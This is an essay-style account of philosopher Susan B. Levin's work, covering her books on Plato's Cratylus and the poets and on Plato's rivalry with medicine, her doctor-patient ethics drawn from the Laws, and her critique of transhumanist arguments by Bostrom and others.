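# Susan B. Levin: from Plato scholarship to the critique of transhumanism

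## Education, Smith College and the book on Plato and the poets

Susan B. Levin is an American philosopher at Smith College, a women's liberal arts college in Northampton, Massachusetts. She works on ancient Greek philosophy and bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences. Until the early 2010s, nearly everything she published was about Plato. Since 2014, much of her writing has argued against transhumanism.

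Bioenhancement means using drugs, genetic change or other biotechnology to raise human capacities instead of treating illness. Transhumanists advocate a radical form of it, in which capacities rise so far that the resulting beings would no longer count as human. They call these beings posthumans, and expect them to reason far better and live far longer than any person. In an interview with Jan Ebbets, *The Debate Over Transhumanism* (2021), Levin said that, in transhumanists' view, no one has yet lived a flourishing life, and no one can while human biology sets the limits.

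People read a Plato scholar on transhumanism because both subjects concern "flourishing". The word translates the Greek *eudaimonia*, living well over a whole life, which was the central aim of Greek ethics. Modern virtue ethics, which descends from the Greeks, starts from good character and flourishing, while its rivals start from rules or total welfare. Transhumanists also have a view of what living well would be, and some of them claim Plato and Aristotle as forerunners. In her 2017 *APA Member Interview* on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), Levin complained that such references are usually "decontextualized and self-serving". Her own claim for the Greeks is fairly modest. They could not have discussed genetics or neuroscience, but they thought hard about which ideals people can set for themselves from inside a human life, and she holds that human beings have no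 other standpoint.

Levin came to philosophy from music. She played the clarinet at a fine-arts academy for her last two years before college, then chose Pomona College in California over a conservatory. She spread her first-year courses across disciplines, and told the Blog of the APA that Ancient Philosophy had captivated her by the end of the term. She took her BA at Pomona and her doctorate at Stanford, with a dissertation on Plato's *Cratylus*, *Words' Semantic Constitution as a Guide to Reality* (1993). In June 2021 she told Ebbets that Smith had been her academic home for nearly 30 years, which puts her arrival at about the time she finished the doctorate. Smith College's profile page, *Susan B. Levin*, lists her as Roe/Straut Professor in the Humanities, professor of philosophy and chair of the philosophy department. She teaches bioethics, ancient and medieval Western philosophy,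 Continental philosophy, and philosophy and literature, the last of which was the subject of her first book.

### The quarrel and the question about names

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates and his companions design an ideal city that allows little poetry. In Books 2 and 3 Socrates cuts passages of Homer in which gods fight one another or heroes fear death, because the city's future guardians would grow up imitating them. In Book 10 he goes further and admits only hymns to the gods and praise of good people. He defends this severity by saying that "there is an old quarrel between philosophy and poetry" (607b), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry* (2003) translates it. But a few lines later he says he will gladly readmit poetry if its lovers can show, in prose, that it benefits cities and human life as well as giving pleasure.

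The offer is odd coming from someone who has just won the argument, and odder because Plato, who wrote it, constantly quotes the poets and borrows their devices. Christopher Moore, in his review of the essay collection *Plato and the Poets*, therefore counts him as apparently a lover of poetry himself. Most interpreters approach the difficulty through what Plato says about imitation and inspiration, but Levin approached it through language, particularly the question in the *Cratylus* of what makes a name correct.

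The Greek word translated as "name" covers proper names, common nouns, adjectives and some verb forms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Cratylus* explains. Hermogenes thinks names are correct by convention, so a thing's correct name is whatever people decide to call it, and they can change it at any time. Cratylus thinks a correct name must meet some natural standard, though he is evasive about what it is. They ask Socrates to judge between them, and he first argues for the natural standard. Naming, he says, is an action like weaving or drilling, and an action needs a suitable tool made by someone who knows the job.

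Socrates takes his example of a name suited to its job from Homer. In the *Iliad*, the Trojan prince Hector calls his small son Scamandrius, but the people of Troy call the boy Astyanax, because his father alone protects the city. "Astyanax" combines *astu*, town, and *anax*, lord. Socrates connects "Hector" with *echein*, to hold or possess. A lord possesses what he rules, so the two names mean nearly the same thing, although in Greek they share only one letter. On this account, the sounds of a name can vary freely as long as the description inside it fits. Socrates then treats "Astyanax" as a general word for kings, correct because "lord of the town" describes what it is to be one. The example is less tidy than he makes it look, because Troy fell before the boy could rule anything, and in Homer the name refers to what his father did.

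Socrates then analyzes more than a hundred Greek words in the same way. He derives *aretê*, excellence, from a phrase meaning "that which always flows", and *phronêsis*, practical wisdom, from "understanding of movement and flux". Because the analysis of compounds has to stop somewhere, he suggests that the simplest words imitate things through the movements of the mouth. The letter rho, for example, resembles motion. The word *sklêron*, "hard", is a problem for this theory. It contains a rho, which he also associates with hardness, and a lambda, which he associates with softness, so the resemblances cancel out. People understand the word anyway, and Socrates concludes that convention must contribute something. He also tells Cratylus that studying words can at best reveal what the original name-givers believed, and they may have been wrong.

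### The argument of the 2001 book

The etymologies fill nearly half the dialogue. Levin argued, first in her dissertation and then in *The Ancient Quarrel between Philosophy and Poetry Revisited* (2001), that Plato spent so much effort on them because he had the poets in mind. The book is short, with 212 pages in five chapters, and the first four return to subjects she had already treated at Stanford and in her early articles.

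Chapter 1 deals with literary etymology, the poets' habit of finding a meaning in a name, which is common in Greek literature. In the *Odyssey*, the hero's grandfather names him Odysseus from a verb for being angry. The chorus of Aeschylus's *Agamemnon* breaks up Helen's name to make her a destroyer of ships, men and cities, and Sophocles's Ajax (*Aias* in Greek) hears his own name in the cry of grief, *aiai*. The audience learns something true about the bearer from such a name, often something that nobody could have known when the parents chose it.

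In chapter 2 Levin turns to the sources of the *Cratylus*. She had argued in *Words' Semantic Constitution as a Guide to Reality* that earlier accounts looked mainly to philosophers and sophists (the paid teachers of rhetoric and argument) and so could not explain why etymology is pivotal in the dialogue. She proposed that Plato was responding critically to techniques and assumptions central to the literary tradition. The text gives her some support. When Hermogenes asks what the natural correctness of names consists in, Socrates first suggests that he consult the sophists. When Hermogenes declines, Socrates sends him to Homer and the other poets, and then discusses the name Astyanax. But the longer Socrates goes on, the more his etymologies point to the philosopher Heraclitus's doctrine that everything is in flux. The influence of the poets probably explains the method and the opening examples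 better than it explains the later etymologies.

Timothy Baxter had also seen poets among Plato's targets. His 1992 book on the *Cratylus* read the etymologies as a critique of the muddled attitude of Greek poets and thinkers towards names. Levin gave the literary tradition a larger part, arguing that Plato both criticised it and took something from it, which he then reworked.

Chapter 3 examines the structure and outcome of the inquiry. Scholars have long complained that the *Cratylus* lacks unity, since Socrates spends most of it building a theory that he then undermines. Levin's solution in the dissertation relies on the concept of a *technê*, a craft or expertise that understands its subject and aims at something good, as opposed to a mere knack. Plato sets out criteria for a *technê* in the *Gorgias*. She argued that in the *Cratylus* he first grants naming that status on those criteria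 and then challenges it at length. On this reading, building the theory and undermining it are both parts of a single test, which etymology fails. The result is mostly negative, but at the end Plato hints at his own theory of Forms, unchanging realities such as beauty itself, and at a different account of what makes a name fitting.

Chapter 4 follows that account into the *Phaedo* and Book 5 of the *Republic* through eponymy, the practice of naming one thing after another. The poets used eponymy to show that a name suited its bearer, as the Trojans' name for Hector's son does. In the *Phaedo*, Socrates says that ordinary things take their names from the Forms in which they share. Simmias, for example, is called both tall and short because he is taller than Socrates and shorter than Phaedo, whereas Tallness itself is never short. In *Republic* 5, Socrates makes a similar point about the many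 beautiful things, each of which will also look ugly in some way. A name therefore applies fully to the Form and only derivatively to Simmias. The poets' question of whether a name fits remains, but the answer now depends on the bearer's relation to a Form rather than on the bearer's family or fate. Analysing the parts of a word cannot reveal that relation.

Levin had prepared this material in three articles: *What's in a Name?* (1995), *Platonic Eponymy and the Literary Tradition* (1996) and *Greek Conceptions of Naming* (1997). The last distinguishes three forms of appropriateness in Plato and the poets. In her dissertation she had also followed the theme into two later dialogues, the *Sophist* and the *Statesman*, where Plato examines how Forms relate to one another. The book has no chapter on those dialogues, but she returned to them in a 2008 essay. The book's final chapter covers the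 *Republic* and the quarrel named in its title.

In chapter 5, she reinterprets Plato's familiar critique of the poets and connects it with the evidence about names. Levin concludes that Plato is a valuable precedent for philosophers who want their subject to learn from literature, as Martha Nussbaum and others were urging in the 1980s and 1990s. Such philosophers have often treated him as an adversary. Her argument relies heavily on the chapters on language. If Plato took both a live philosophical problem and a concept from the poets, he was already doing what these philosophers recommend, whatever restrictions Socrates imposes on the poets of his imaginary city. A critic could accept every step about names and still deny that it softens Book 10, because Plato could borrow a concept from Homer and also think that Homer is bad for the young.

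### Rival readings

The strongest challenge to Levin's view of the etymologies came two years later, in David Sedley's book on the *Cratylus*. Sedley holds that Plato was entirely serious about them. Ancient readers accepted the derivations as good ones and assumed that somebody had deliberately coined words to describe the world, much as people now coin acronyms. He argues that Plato would have regarded etymology as consistent with scientific practice, even though Plato never explicitly calls it a *technê*. Levin claims nearly the opposite, that naming is first presented as a *technê* and then loses that status.

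Sedley and Levin disagree less than it first appears. Sedley separates recovering what the name-givers believed from finding out whether they were right, and he attributes to Plato only the view that the first is possible. He also thinks Plato found the name-givers badly mistaken in ethics. So he and Levin agree that words are an unsafe guide to reality where it matters most, but differ over how much respect Plato kept for etymology. The reviewer of Sedley's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews was convinced that Plato took etymology seriously, but thought Sedley had underrated convention. Socrates seems to allow that a word can work even when most of its sounds are unlike the thing it names. If he does, etymology is an even less reliable guide than Sedley supposes, which brings the dialogue somewhat closer to Levin's reading.

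Levin's reading is also vulnerable to disagreement about when the dialogues were written. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites her book among those that place the *Cratylus* in the same period as the *Phaedo*, which is a common view. Other scholars put it later, near the *Theaetetus* and the *Sophist*. Levin thinks Plato hints at ideas at the end of the *Cratylus* and develops them in the *Phaedo*. If the *Cratylus* came later, the two dialogues would still treat naming in similar ways, but the *Phaedo* could not be developing ideas from the *Cratylus*.

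Glenn Most argues in the opening essay of Destrée and Herrmann's *Plato and the Poets* (2011) that Plato may have invented the quarrel between philosophy and poetry, and Moore summarises his evidence. Xenophanes, the early philosopher best known for attacking Homer's gods, wrote verse himself and objected to what the epics claimed, not to poetry itself. Heraclitus insulted Hesiod and Archilochus, but he was equally rude about Pythagoras. The early poets do not single out philosophers for criticism. Words for "philosophy" first appear in surviving poetry in a comedy by Aristophanes from 391 BCE, when Plato was already an adult, and they are not derogatory there. Comic playwrights did mock intellectuals in Plato's lifetime, but that is hardly evidence of an ancient quarrel. Plato has Socrates quote several scraps of hostile verse as proof of the quarrel, but they come from lost poems of unknown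 date.

If Most is right, the title of Levin's book refers to something that did not exist before Plato wrote about it. Her main thesis does not depend on its existence, because the thesis concerns what Plato took from the poets and how he changed it. Most's view may even support her thesis slightly, since a writer who had borrowed heavily from the poets would have had a motive to distinguish his work sharply from theirs and to make the division look old.

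Levin's method raises a different worry. Her second monograph, on Plato and Greek medicine, also treats him as a philosopher in competition with another discipline. Its reviewer, in *Plato's Rivalry with Medicine* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), warned that scholars who expect Plato to keep marking philosophy's boundaries may overlook comparisons within a discipline, such as between one doctor and another. The warning also applies to the poetry book, because Homer and Aeschylus did different things with names and the broad label "the literary tradition" covers both.

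## Plato's dispute with medicine and its use for doctors and patients

Levin's second book, *Plato's Rivalry with Medicine* (2014), grew partly out of her teaching. In 2006 she began offering a course at Smith called Topics in Medical Ethics, and at about the same time she became interested in what Plato said about doctors, starting with the *Republic*. The book took eight years, according to Falla (2015), in *How Plato Speaks to Contemporary Bioethics*, a profile for Smith College. She published several articles first, and the earliest on medicine listed in PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, is *Eryximachus' Tale* (2009), about the doctor in Plato's *Symposium*. *The Doctor-Patient Tie in Plato's Laws* (2012) draws on the discussion of medicine in the *Laws*, Plato's last and longest dialogue, for modern medical ethics.

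Most scholars think Plato admired medicine throughout his work. McPherran (2006), for example, finds in *Medicine, Magic, and Religion in Plato's Symposium* that Plato consistently treats medicine as the model for lesser kinds of expertise. Levin argues that his admiration had limits from the start, that it turned into rivalry, and that he made peace with doctors only in the *Laws*. She also has to explain why this dispute ended when his disputes with the poets and the teachers of rhetoric never did.

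### What doctors and philosophers both claimed

Greek cities did not license doctors, so anyone could offer cures, and a serious doctor had to convince people that he practised a *technê*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne*, translating the word as "craft" or "art" may bring in modern assumptions about theory and practice. Levin describes *technê* in Plato's *Gorgias* as a "rational purposive discipline". The dialogue's criteria for a *technê* require understanding, including the ability to explain what one does. Levin had already applied these criteria to naming in her work on the *Cratylus*.

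The best evidence for what doctors thought of themselves is the Hippocratic Corpus, a collection of several dozen medical treatises by many writers, most of them written in the fifth and fourth centuries BCE. These writers wanted medicine to count as a *technê*, and Maria Luisa Garofalo, who reviewed Levin's book, notes that they therefore denied that luck played any part in their successes. They also wrote about regimen, the right way of eating, drinking and exercising, for healthy people as well as sick ones. Such advice covers most of a person's day and presupposes a view of what human beings are and what is good for them, which philosophers considered their own subject.

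Plato and the Hippocratic writers could both claim to treat the whole person, but they disagreed about what the whole was. Şimşek (2026) explains in *The interrelationship between soul and body* that Hippocratic writers connected health with seasons, winds, places and habits. Plato instead connected it with the soul and the city. Levin returned to this dispute in *Contributions of Hippocratic Medicine and Plato to Today's Debate Over Health* (2023) to question the authority of biomedicine.

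Plato comes close to stating the disagreement in the *Charmides*, where Socrates quotes a Thracian doctor who thinks Greek doctors fail to cure most diseases because they try to cure the body without the soul. Levin refers to the passage only in her notes, although it is more openly critical of Greek medicine than much of what she discusses at length. But it would have been awkward evidence for her, since the critic is another doctor.

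### The growing rivalry

In the *Gorgias*, Socrates relies on medicine to show that rhetoric is a mere knack. He compares rhetoric to cookery, which pleases the body though cooks don't know what is good for it. Medicine meets every test for a *technê*, because doctors know the body, understand the causes of its states and aim at health. But health is a good of the body, and Socrates thinks the soul matters far more, so he ranks medicine below the art that looks after the soul.

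Levin thinks this ranking already contains a conflict over the desires for food, drink and sex, which she calls "The Big Three". Hippocratic writers sometimes recommended indulging these desires for the sake of health. Socrates spends much of the dialogue arguing, mainly against Callicles, that indulgence harms the soul. Callicles thinks the best life consists in having large desires and satisfying them. Levin therefore devotes her first chapter to Callicles, rhetoric and the idea of a *technê*, and turns to medicine only in the second.

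Alex Long, the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, agrees that Hippocratic writers claimed more for medicine than Plato did, but points out that this difference does not prove Plato was criticising anybody. The favourable review in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2015) offers part of an answer. Nobody can show which treatises Plato had read, and attempts to match his one famous remark about Hippocrates' method to a surviving text have failed. The reviewer thinks Levin needs only the weaker assumption that Plato knew the general outlook of the doctors around him, and finds that assumption defensible. It is defensible, but it does not refute Long's point, because Plato could have known what doctors claimed, and even disagreed with them, without writing the *Gorgias* against them. Socrates ranks medicine below politics in that dialogue, but he shows little sign of hostility to it,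 and he places it, with physical training, in charge of the trades that serve the body.

Levin finds more evidence in the *Symposium*, in which guests at a drinking party give speeches in praise of love. Pausanias distinguishes a better and a worse kind of love. The doctor Eryximachus, who speaks next, says that medicine has taught him how far love extends, and he finds both kinds in the body, farming, music and divination. Levin reads the speech as Plato showing what happens when someone who understands bodies assumes that he therefore understands nature as a whole and how to live well. She thinks the many readers who have taken it as a parody of pompous medical talk underrate it. Eryximachus also says little about the virtues of the soul, which Levin takes as a sign that he resembles Callicles.

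Long explains the silence more simply: Pausanias had just talked about virtue at length, and Eryximachus was extending his distinction to subjects Pausanias had left out. Long also doubts that Eryximachus quite represents the medical profession, since so much of the speech is about other things, and he notes that Socrates later criticises Agathon and Aristophanes instead. The Bryn Mawr reviewer finds parallels to Eryximachus' ideas in Hippocratic treatises, which supports Levin's view that he speaks for medicine, but she doesn't answer the point about Pausanias. Levin would lose little by giving up the argument from silence, because the doctor's confident move from the body to the whole universe is much better evidence of overreaching. That evidence is also open to dispute. Candiotto (2015), in *Plato's cosmological medicine in the discourse of Eryximachus in the Symposium*, compares the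 speech with the *Timaeus*, Plato's account of how the universe came to be, and finds its thesis consistent with Plato's own view of the cosmos.

The rivalry is strongest in the *Republic*. In Book 3, Socrates praises Asclepius, the legendary founder of medicine, for treating wounds and passing illnesses and then sending people back to their lives. He objects to long regimens that keep incurable patients alive. A carpenter, he says, will tell a doctor who prescribes one that he has no time to be ill. Levin points out that doctors may still treat disease, but they lose the task of advising the healthy on how to live, a large part of Hippocratic medicine, to the philosophers. Doctors must also withhold treatment from some seriously ill people, either because the illness stops them from doing their work or because their souls are corrupt beyond repair, and in the ideal city only philosophers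 can make these judgments.

Levin then concludes that for Plato medicine is no longer a *technê*, though she acknowledges that he never says so openly. The Bryn Mawr reviewer calls this step probably the most provocative in the book. A *technê* requires practitioners who understand the good they aim at and can work on their own judgement. According to the *Republic*, no one can properly understand any good thing, including health, without knowing the Form of the Good. Doctors belong to the city's producing class, which lacks this knowledge, so they need philosophers to supervise them.

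The argument may apply to other crafts as well as medicine. Shoemakers and builders do not know the Form of the Good either, and Levin accepts that only philosophy deserves to be called a *technê* in the ideal city. If every other craft loses its standing for the same reason, medicine's loss does not show that Plato had a particular quarrel with doctors. In Book 1 he had also openly endorsed the doctor as a standard example of an expert who seeks the good of those in his care, and any evidence that he tacitly demoted medicine has to outweigh that endorsement.

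Long objects to Levin's reading of Book 3. He argues that Socrates is contrasting two uses of medicine there, without reference to philosophy. When Levin says that Plato comments on doctors "qua philosopher", she assumes the opposition between philosophy and medicine that she needs to establish. Socrates speaks in the passage as the designer of a city, and his companion teases him for turning Asclepius into a politician. The proposal that philosophers should rule first appears in Book 5. Long seems right about the passage. Levin can still argue that once the philosophers take charge, they decide whom to treat, and that doctors end the dialogue with less independence than they had in Book 3. This makes the doctors' demotion more a consequence of Plato's politics than an attack on medicine.

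### Why the dispute ended

Levin also explains the reconciliation politically. In the *Republic*, Plato thought that one true philosopher in power would be enough to secure a good city. In the *Laws*, the unnamed Athenian who leads the discussion says that no human could hold complete power without becoming arrogant and unjust (713c), and that even a ruler who adequately grasped the theory would end up serving his own desires (875b). Levin places the *Statesman* between the two, as a dialogue in which Plato shows more interest in what the crafts contribute to a city.

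Levin is struck that Plato, having lost faith in the best people, raised his opinion of ordinary citizens. Magnesia, the city planned in the *Laws*, educates all its citizens to make sound judgements, and it has officials and private people watch over one another. In the *Republic*, deciding whether to treat a patient meant judging the patient's whole life and character, which only a philosopher could do. Magnesia relies on education, law and public scrutiny instead, so doctors can concentrate on medicine, which Plato again recognises as a *technê*. Doctors there are resident foreigners, and the only ones who may sit as expert jurors in certain cases. Poets and rhetoricians do not benefit in the same way, because Plato still regards them as rivals over how people should live.

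Plato does not value health more highly in the *Laws*, even though he regards doctors more highly there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Laws* (2026) explains that the Athenian classes health with wealth as a "human" good, which benefits people only if they are virtuous. The doctors of Magnesia have regained their expertise but no longer claim authority over flourishing, so on Levin's account the dispute is settled largely on Plato's terms.

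Levin's account depends on the order in which Plato wrote the dialogues. She says in an early footnote that "some controversy abides" about this, which Long calls quite an understatement. The Bryn Mawr reviewer defends her choice to concentrate on five dialogues because it lets her rely on cautious relative dates. Studies of Plato's style support the broad sequence, placing the *Gorgias* and *Symposium* in the earliest group, the *Republic* in the middle, and the *Statesman* and *Laws* in the latest. However, they cannot show that the *Gorgias* came before the *Symposium*, so they do not support the first stage of the growing rivalry. Some scholars accept all these dates but deny that Plato's views changed much, and Long complains that Levin says little about alternatives to her developmental approach.

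All three reviewers regret what Levin left out. Long wanted a chapter on the *Timaeus*, whose main speaker is an authority on both body and soul and combines medicine with cosmology and psychology. In that dialogue, philosophy and medicine are neither rivals nor former rivals. The Bryn Mawr reviewer supposes that Levin omitted it because it is about medical theory, not the profession's standing, but agrees that it might have helped explain the *Laws*. Garofalo adds the *Phaedrus*, where Socrates says that medicine and good rhetoric follow much the same method.

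The *Phaedrus* is probably a bigger problem for Levin than the *Timaeus*. The *Timaeus* is a late work, so its respect for medicine fits a late reconciliation reasonably well. But the *Phaedrus* belongs to the same stylistic group as the *Republic*, where Levin thinks medicine's standing with Plato was lowest. If Plato could praise the doctors' method in one work and deny them a *technê* in another from the same period, his opinion of medicine declined less steadily than her sequence of dialogues suggests.

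### Two kinds of doctor

In Book 4 of the *Laws* (720a-e), the Athenian describes two ways of practising medicine. In the translation on Ellopos, a website of Greek texts, slave doctors hurry between slave patients or wait for them in dispensaries. A slave doctor doesn't discuss the patient's complaint. He prescribes what experience suggests "as if he had exact knowledge", gives his orders like a tyrant and rushes off to the next case. A free doctor who treats free people looks into the origins of the illness and talks with the patient and his friends. He learns from the patient, teaches him as far as he can, and prescribes nothing until he has persuaded him. This is close to the distinction in the *Gorgias* between a knack, which the slave doctor has, and the free doctor's *technê*.

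Levin thinks the free doctor's conversation offers a way to resolve the modern dispute between paternalism and patient autonomy. Under paternalism, the doctor decides what is best for the patient, while the autonomy model, which gained ground in bioethics from the 1970s, makes the patient's judgement final. She thinks both set doctor and patient against each other. In her 2012 article, she examined two prominent proposed alternatives and concluded that they returned to paternalism, because both were still based on the assumption that doctors have superior values as well as superior knowledge. She then drew from Plato four criteria for a truly collaborative relationship.

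Falla lists four principles in Levin's account of the *Laws*. Medical values are human values, so medicine has no separate sphere in which doctors are the natural judges. The relationship between doctor and patient belongs within society as a whole. Both are equally equipped to take part in it. Transparency must be widespread, so that others can see and correct what doctors do.

The third principle is more plausible once one separates medical questions from questions about how to live. Suppose a patient must choose between an operation that may add a year of life and a treatment that promises fewer but easier months. The surgeon knows the risks much better than the patient does, but surgical training does not teach anyone which of those lives is better to live. On that question, Levin thinks the patient is an equal partner and may be the superior one. The doctor still has real authority,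 but over fewer questions than doctors have often assumed.

"Plato and contemporary bioethics", Levin's post on Oxford University Press's blog, draws some practical conclusions. The bioethicist Linda Emanuel had argued that professional associations are the natural bodies to set standards of accountability for doctors. Levin replies that everyone is fallible, with or without bad intentions, and that Plato therefore had people in different roles oversee one another. She also objects to paying doctors to behave well. Plato compared the appetite for money to a leaky jar that can't be filled, and if he was right, a bonus for good conduct may encourage a vice. She would prefer public honours, like the seats at athletic games awarded in Magnesia, the city in Plato's *Laws*, together with an education in values that begins in primary school. She does not propose adopting Plato's account unchanged.

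The passage about the two doctors does not support all of this by itself. The Athenian uses the story to explain that a good legislator, like the free doctor, should try to persuade people before commanding them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the free doctor had to persuade, since neither Athens nor Magnesia let doctors compel free adults. And although he listens, he is still persuading the patient to accept his own prescription, which falls short of an equal partnership. To reach that idea, Levin needs the rest of the dialogue, with its fallible rulers and educated citizens. This may be why her chapter on the *Laws* is mostly about politics, which surprised Long, who had expected a focus on 720a-e. He also points out that the passage again compares doctors with other doctors.

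The model also does not extend to everyone in Magnesia. The city depends on slaves and foreigners for trade and menial work, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* explains, and the slaves in the Athenian's example get the hurried doctor. Levin can drop the slavery and keep the principle, but the citizens' education is harder to drop because it equips them to discuss their treatment. A hospital that adopted her model would have to apply it to patients who never had such an education. Plato anticipated a related complaint. In Book 9 the Athenian imagines an untrained doctor who overhears the free doctor at work and laughs at him for educating a man who only wants to get well (857c-d), and when asked whether the untrained doctor would be right to laugh, he answers, "Perhaps he would".

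### Plato instead of Aristotle

When bioethicists looked to the Greeks at all, most chose Aristotle, and particularly his idea of practical wisdom (*phronêsis*), the ability to judge well what to do in particular circumstances. The idea is attractive because doctors must make decisions that no rule can settle, such as how much to say to a frightened patient or when to stop a treatment.

Levin objects that Aristotle makes the practically wise person superior in character as well as in judgement. If the good doctor is such a person, she argues, he will have "categorical supremacy" over the patient, which brings back paternalism under a more flattering name. In the *Laws*, Plato instead starts from weaknesses and abilities that doctors and patients share.

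Long finds this ungenerous and asks why the wisdom must belong to the doctor alone. Aristotle did not consider practical wisdom a medical skill. A patient may have more of it than the doctor, and two people who both have some can deliberate together, which is roughly what Levin wants. Her criticism works better against bioethicists who treat practical wisdom as the special virtue of a good physician. The comparison is also uneven, because she uses Plato's most egalitarian work and sets aside the *Republic*, which gives the wise far more authority than Aristotle ever does. She would answer that Plato is useful because he changed his mind, having defended rule by experts as strongly as anyone before finding reasons to give it up. The Bryn Mawr reviewer was persuaded that this history is relevant to modern bioethics, and singled out the pages on the doctors of Magnesia as especially valuable.

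## The move from ancient medicine to human enhancement

In October 2014 Levin published two short pieces three days apart, according to Smith College. One was her blog post on Plato and bioethics, and the other was "Transhumanism and Enhancement", a 12-page article for an online encyclopedia of the life sciences and the earliest of her listed works on the subject. Falla reports that in this article Levin criticised transhumanists both for misusing the ancient Greeks and for ignoring them. She concluded that people settle such questions by their values, "not just as specialists but as citizens and human beings". That autumn she also spoke about transhumanism to a colleague's neuroscience students.

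In 2017 Levin told the Blog of the APA that teaching herself bioethics was the professional achievement she was proudest of. When she teaches the *Republic*, her students chuckle and grimace at Plato's view that a philosopher's education should last until the age of 50. By 2017 Levin was past 50 herself, and she felt that subjects she had pursued separately for decades were coming together in a way she could not have predicted five years earlier.

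She gave two reasons for taking up the subject. The misuse of Greek philosophers pained her because she shares their belief that doing philosophy and living virtuously are the same endeavour. She also thought that earlier critics were right to reject transhumanism but had not examined its assumptions about the mind, ethics, politics and knowledge thoroughly enough. Many of them objected, for example, that enhancement would increase inequality. She later explained in the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* that regulation and subsidies could answer that objection, leaving transhumanists free to carry on. She wanted to ask whether anyone should commit huge resources to the project at all.

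### The case for enhancement

The central claim of transhumanism is moral rather than predictive. As the Eugenics Archive explains, transhumanists hold that radical enhancement is good to pursue.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends a careful version of this claim in his essay "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up". He considers three capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking, and enjoying life and responding to it with appropriate feeling. He counts a being as posthuman if at least one of these capacities goes far beyond the present human limit. Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for people alive now. He does not say that every such life would be good or that everyone ought to want one.

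Bostrom argues from a series of small improvements. Suppose that a woman's health stops declining, her memory improves, she begins to follow more difficult music and mathematics, and she grows closer to her friends. She would welcome each change by standards she already has, and it would be strange if such changes stopped being good exactly at the present limits of human biology. If they came slowly enough, she could remain the same person, as a child does while growing up. Bostrom regards such enhancement as continuous with older ideals, and his *A History of Transhumanist Thought* traces the movement's roots to a humanism based on empirical science and critical reason.

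In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups, and that people still care mostly about those near them and about the near future. But a few people can now kill millions with modern weapons, and billions of people can damage the climate through acts that each seem harmless. Persson and Savulescu think moral education works too slowly to meet these threats, so they want research into biomedical ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. Levin counts them among the transhumanists, which is a little misleading here because a reader could accept everything in the book without wanting posthumans.

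### Becoming like a god

According to *Theurgy and Transhumanism*, the transhumanist Mark Walker says that transhumanism takes inspiration from Plato's injunction to become godlike. Bostrom also borrows from Plato, using the cave in Book 7 of the *Republic*, where chained prisoners take shadows for reality until one of them is freed and led up into the daylight. He suggests that the limits of the human brain may be keeping everyone in such a cave. He compares philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs because he thinks the brain is so badly suited to philosophy.

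Levin replied in *Antiquity's Missive to Transhumanism* (2017) that transhumanists claim this ancestry to reassure people who fear a complete break between human and posthuman life, and that they have misunderstood Prometheus, Plato and Aristotle. Plato's prisoner escapes the cave through education, above all through philosophy, which Bostrom thinks human brains are unfit for. Levin holds that the Greeks used the gods as regulative ideals, meaning standards to guide a life, so a person could try to become wiser with a god's wisdom in mind without expecting to become a god.

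She also finds an ambiguity in what transhumanists promise. If posthumans would only have more reason and virtue, they would be excellent human beings, and more modest improvements might be enough to produce them. If they would be an entirely different kind of being, transhumanists cannot show people that such an existence would be worth having, because people can judge it only by human standards.

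In *Human Nature and Aspiring the Divine*, Malanowski and Baima (2022) defend the transhumanists by citing Greek passages that are awkward for Levin. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates says that one should escape the mortal world by "becoming like god as far as possible" (176a-b). Near the end of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle rejects the advice that humans should think human thoughts, and urges them to live by the divine element in themselves. Malanowski and Baima conclude that the ambiguity Levin criticises was already present in the Greeks, who thought people were partly mortal and partly divine. They compare the change from human to posthuman to a novice becoming a champion bodybuilder, who gives up the habits of a couch potato but keeps and develops his original dedication. On this view, a posthuman would develop the reason that people already have and lose the biological obstacles to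 it.

These passages show that Levin goes too far in denying any shared vision. Plato and Aristotle did want people to rise above ordinary human concerns, and Plato could be very gloomy about the body. But Socrates goes on to say that one becomes like god by becoming just and pious, with wisdom, and people can attempt that with the bodies they have. Malanowski and Baima rely on the *Phaedo* for Plato's pessimism, but it supports transhumanists who want to live for centuries even less, because its philosopher looks forward to leaving his body. Malanowski and Baima accept that the reliance on technology may be a real difference, though they add that some later Platonists used magic for similar purposes.

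Bostrom also argues from Aristotle that if the human good consists in developing and exercising reason, it would be good to become a posthuman with more of it. Levin replies in *Enhancing Future Children* (2017) that, for Aristotle, rational capacity has value when people exercise it well, guided by an idea of what a flourishing life is, and not for its own sake. This shows that greater capacity would not be enough, but someone who already had good aims might still pursue them better with a better mind. So Levin also needs to show that the kind of reason transhumanists want to increase is flawed.

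### Reason as information processing

Levin took up that task in *Upgrading Discussions of Cognitive Enhancement* (2016). According to PhilPeople, she was responding partly to an article by Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu, who argued that cognitive enhancement would directly improve people's autonomy. Her disagreement with them about autonomy became a larger theme in her 2021 book. She also found that they and their allies meant different things by cognition. Schaefer and his colleagues concentrate on logic, comprehension and critical analysis. In another article, Savulescu describes rationality as the capacity to make normative judgements and counts empathy, patience and a sense of humour as kinds of intelligence.

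Levin sees one dominant view of reason behind this variety, that it consists of acquiring, processing and using information. She told the APA that this view leaves out the creativity and insight that philosophy and scientific discovery both depend on. It also leaves out the understanding of the good that Plato requires for a *technê*. A machine could calculate the dose of a drug faster than any doctor without understanding why health matters.

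Malanowski and Baima concede much of this, and call transhumanism's neglect of the difference a significant failure. But they point out that Plato also wanted his future rulers to have good memories and learn quickly, so processing power matters even if it is not wisdom. They also accuse Levin of conflating the proposal to enhance human beings with the proposal to build superintelligent machines. Her complaint about value-neutral intelligence applies better to the machines, since transhumanists write at length about how enhancement would serve human flourishing.

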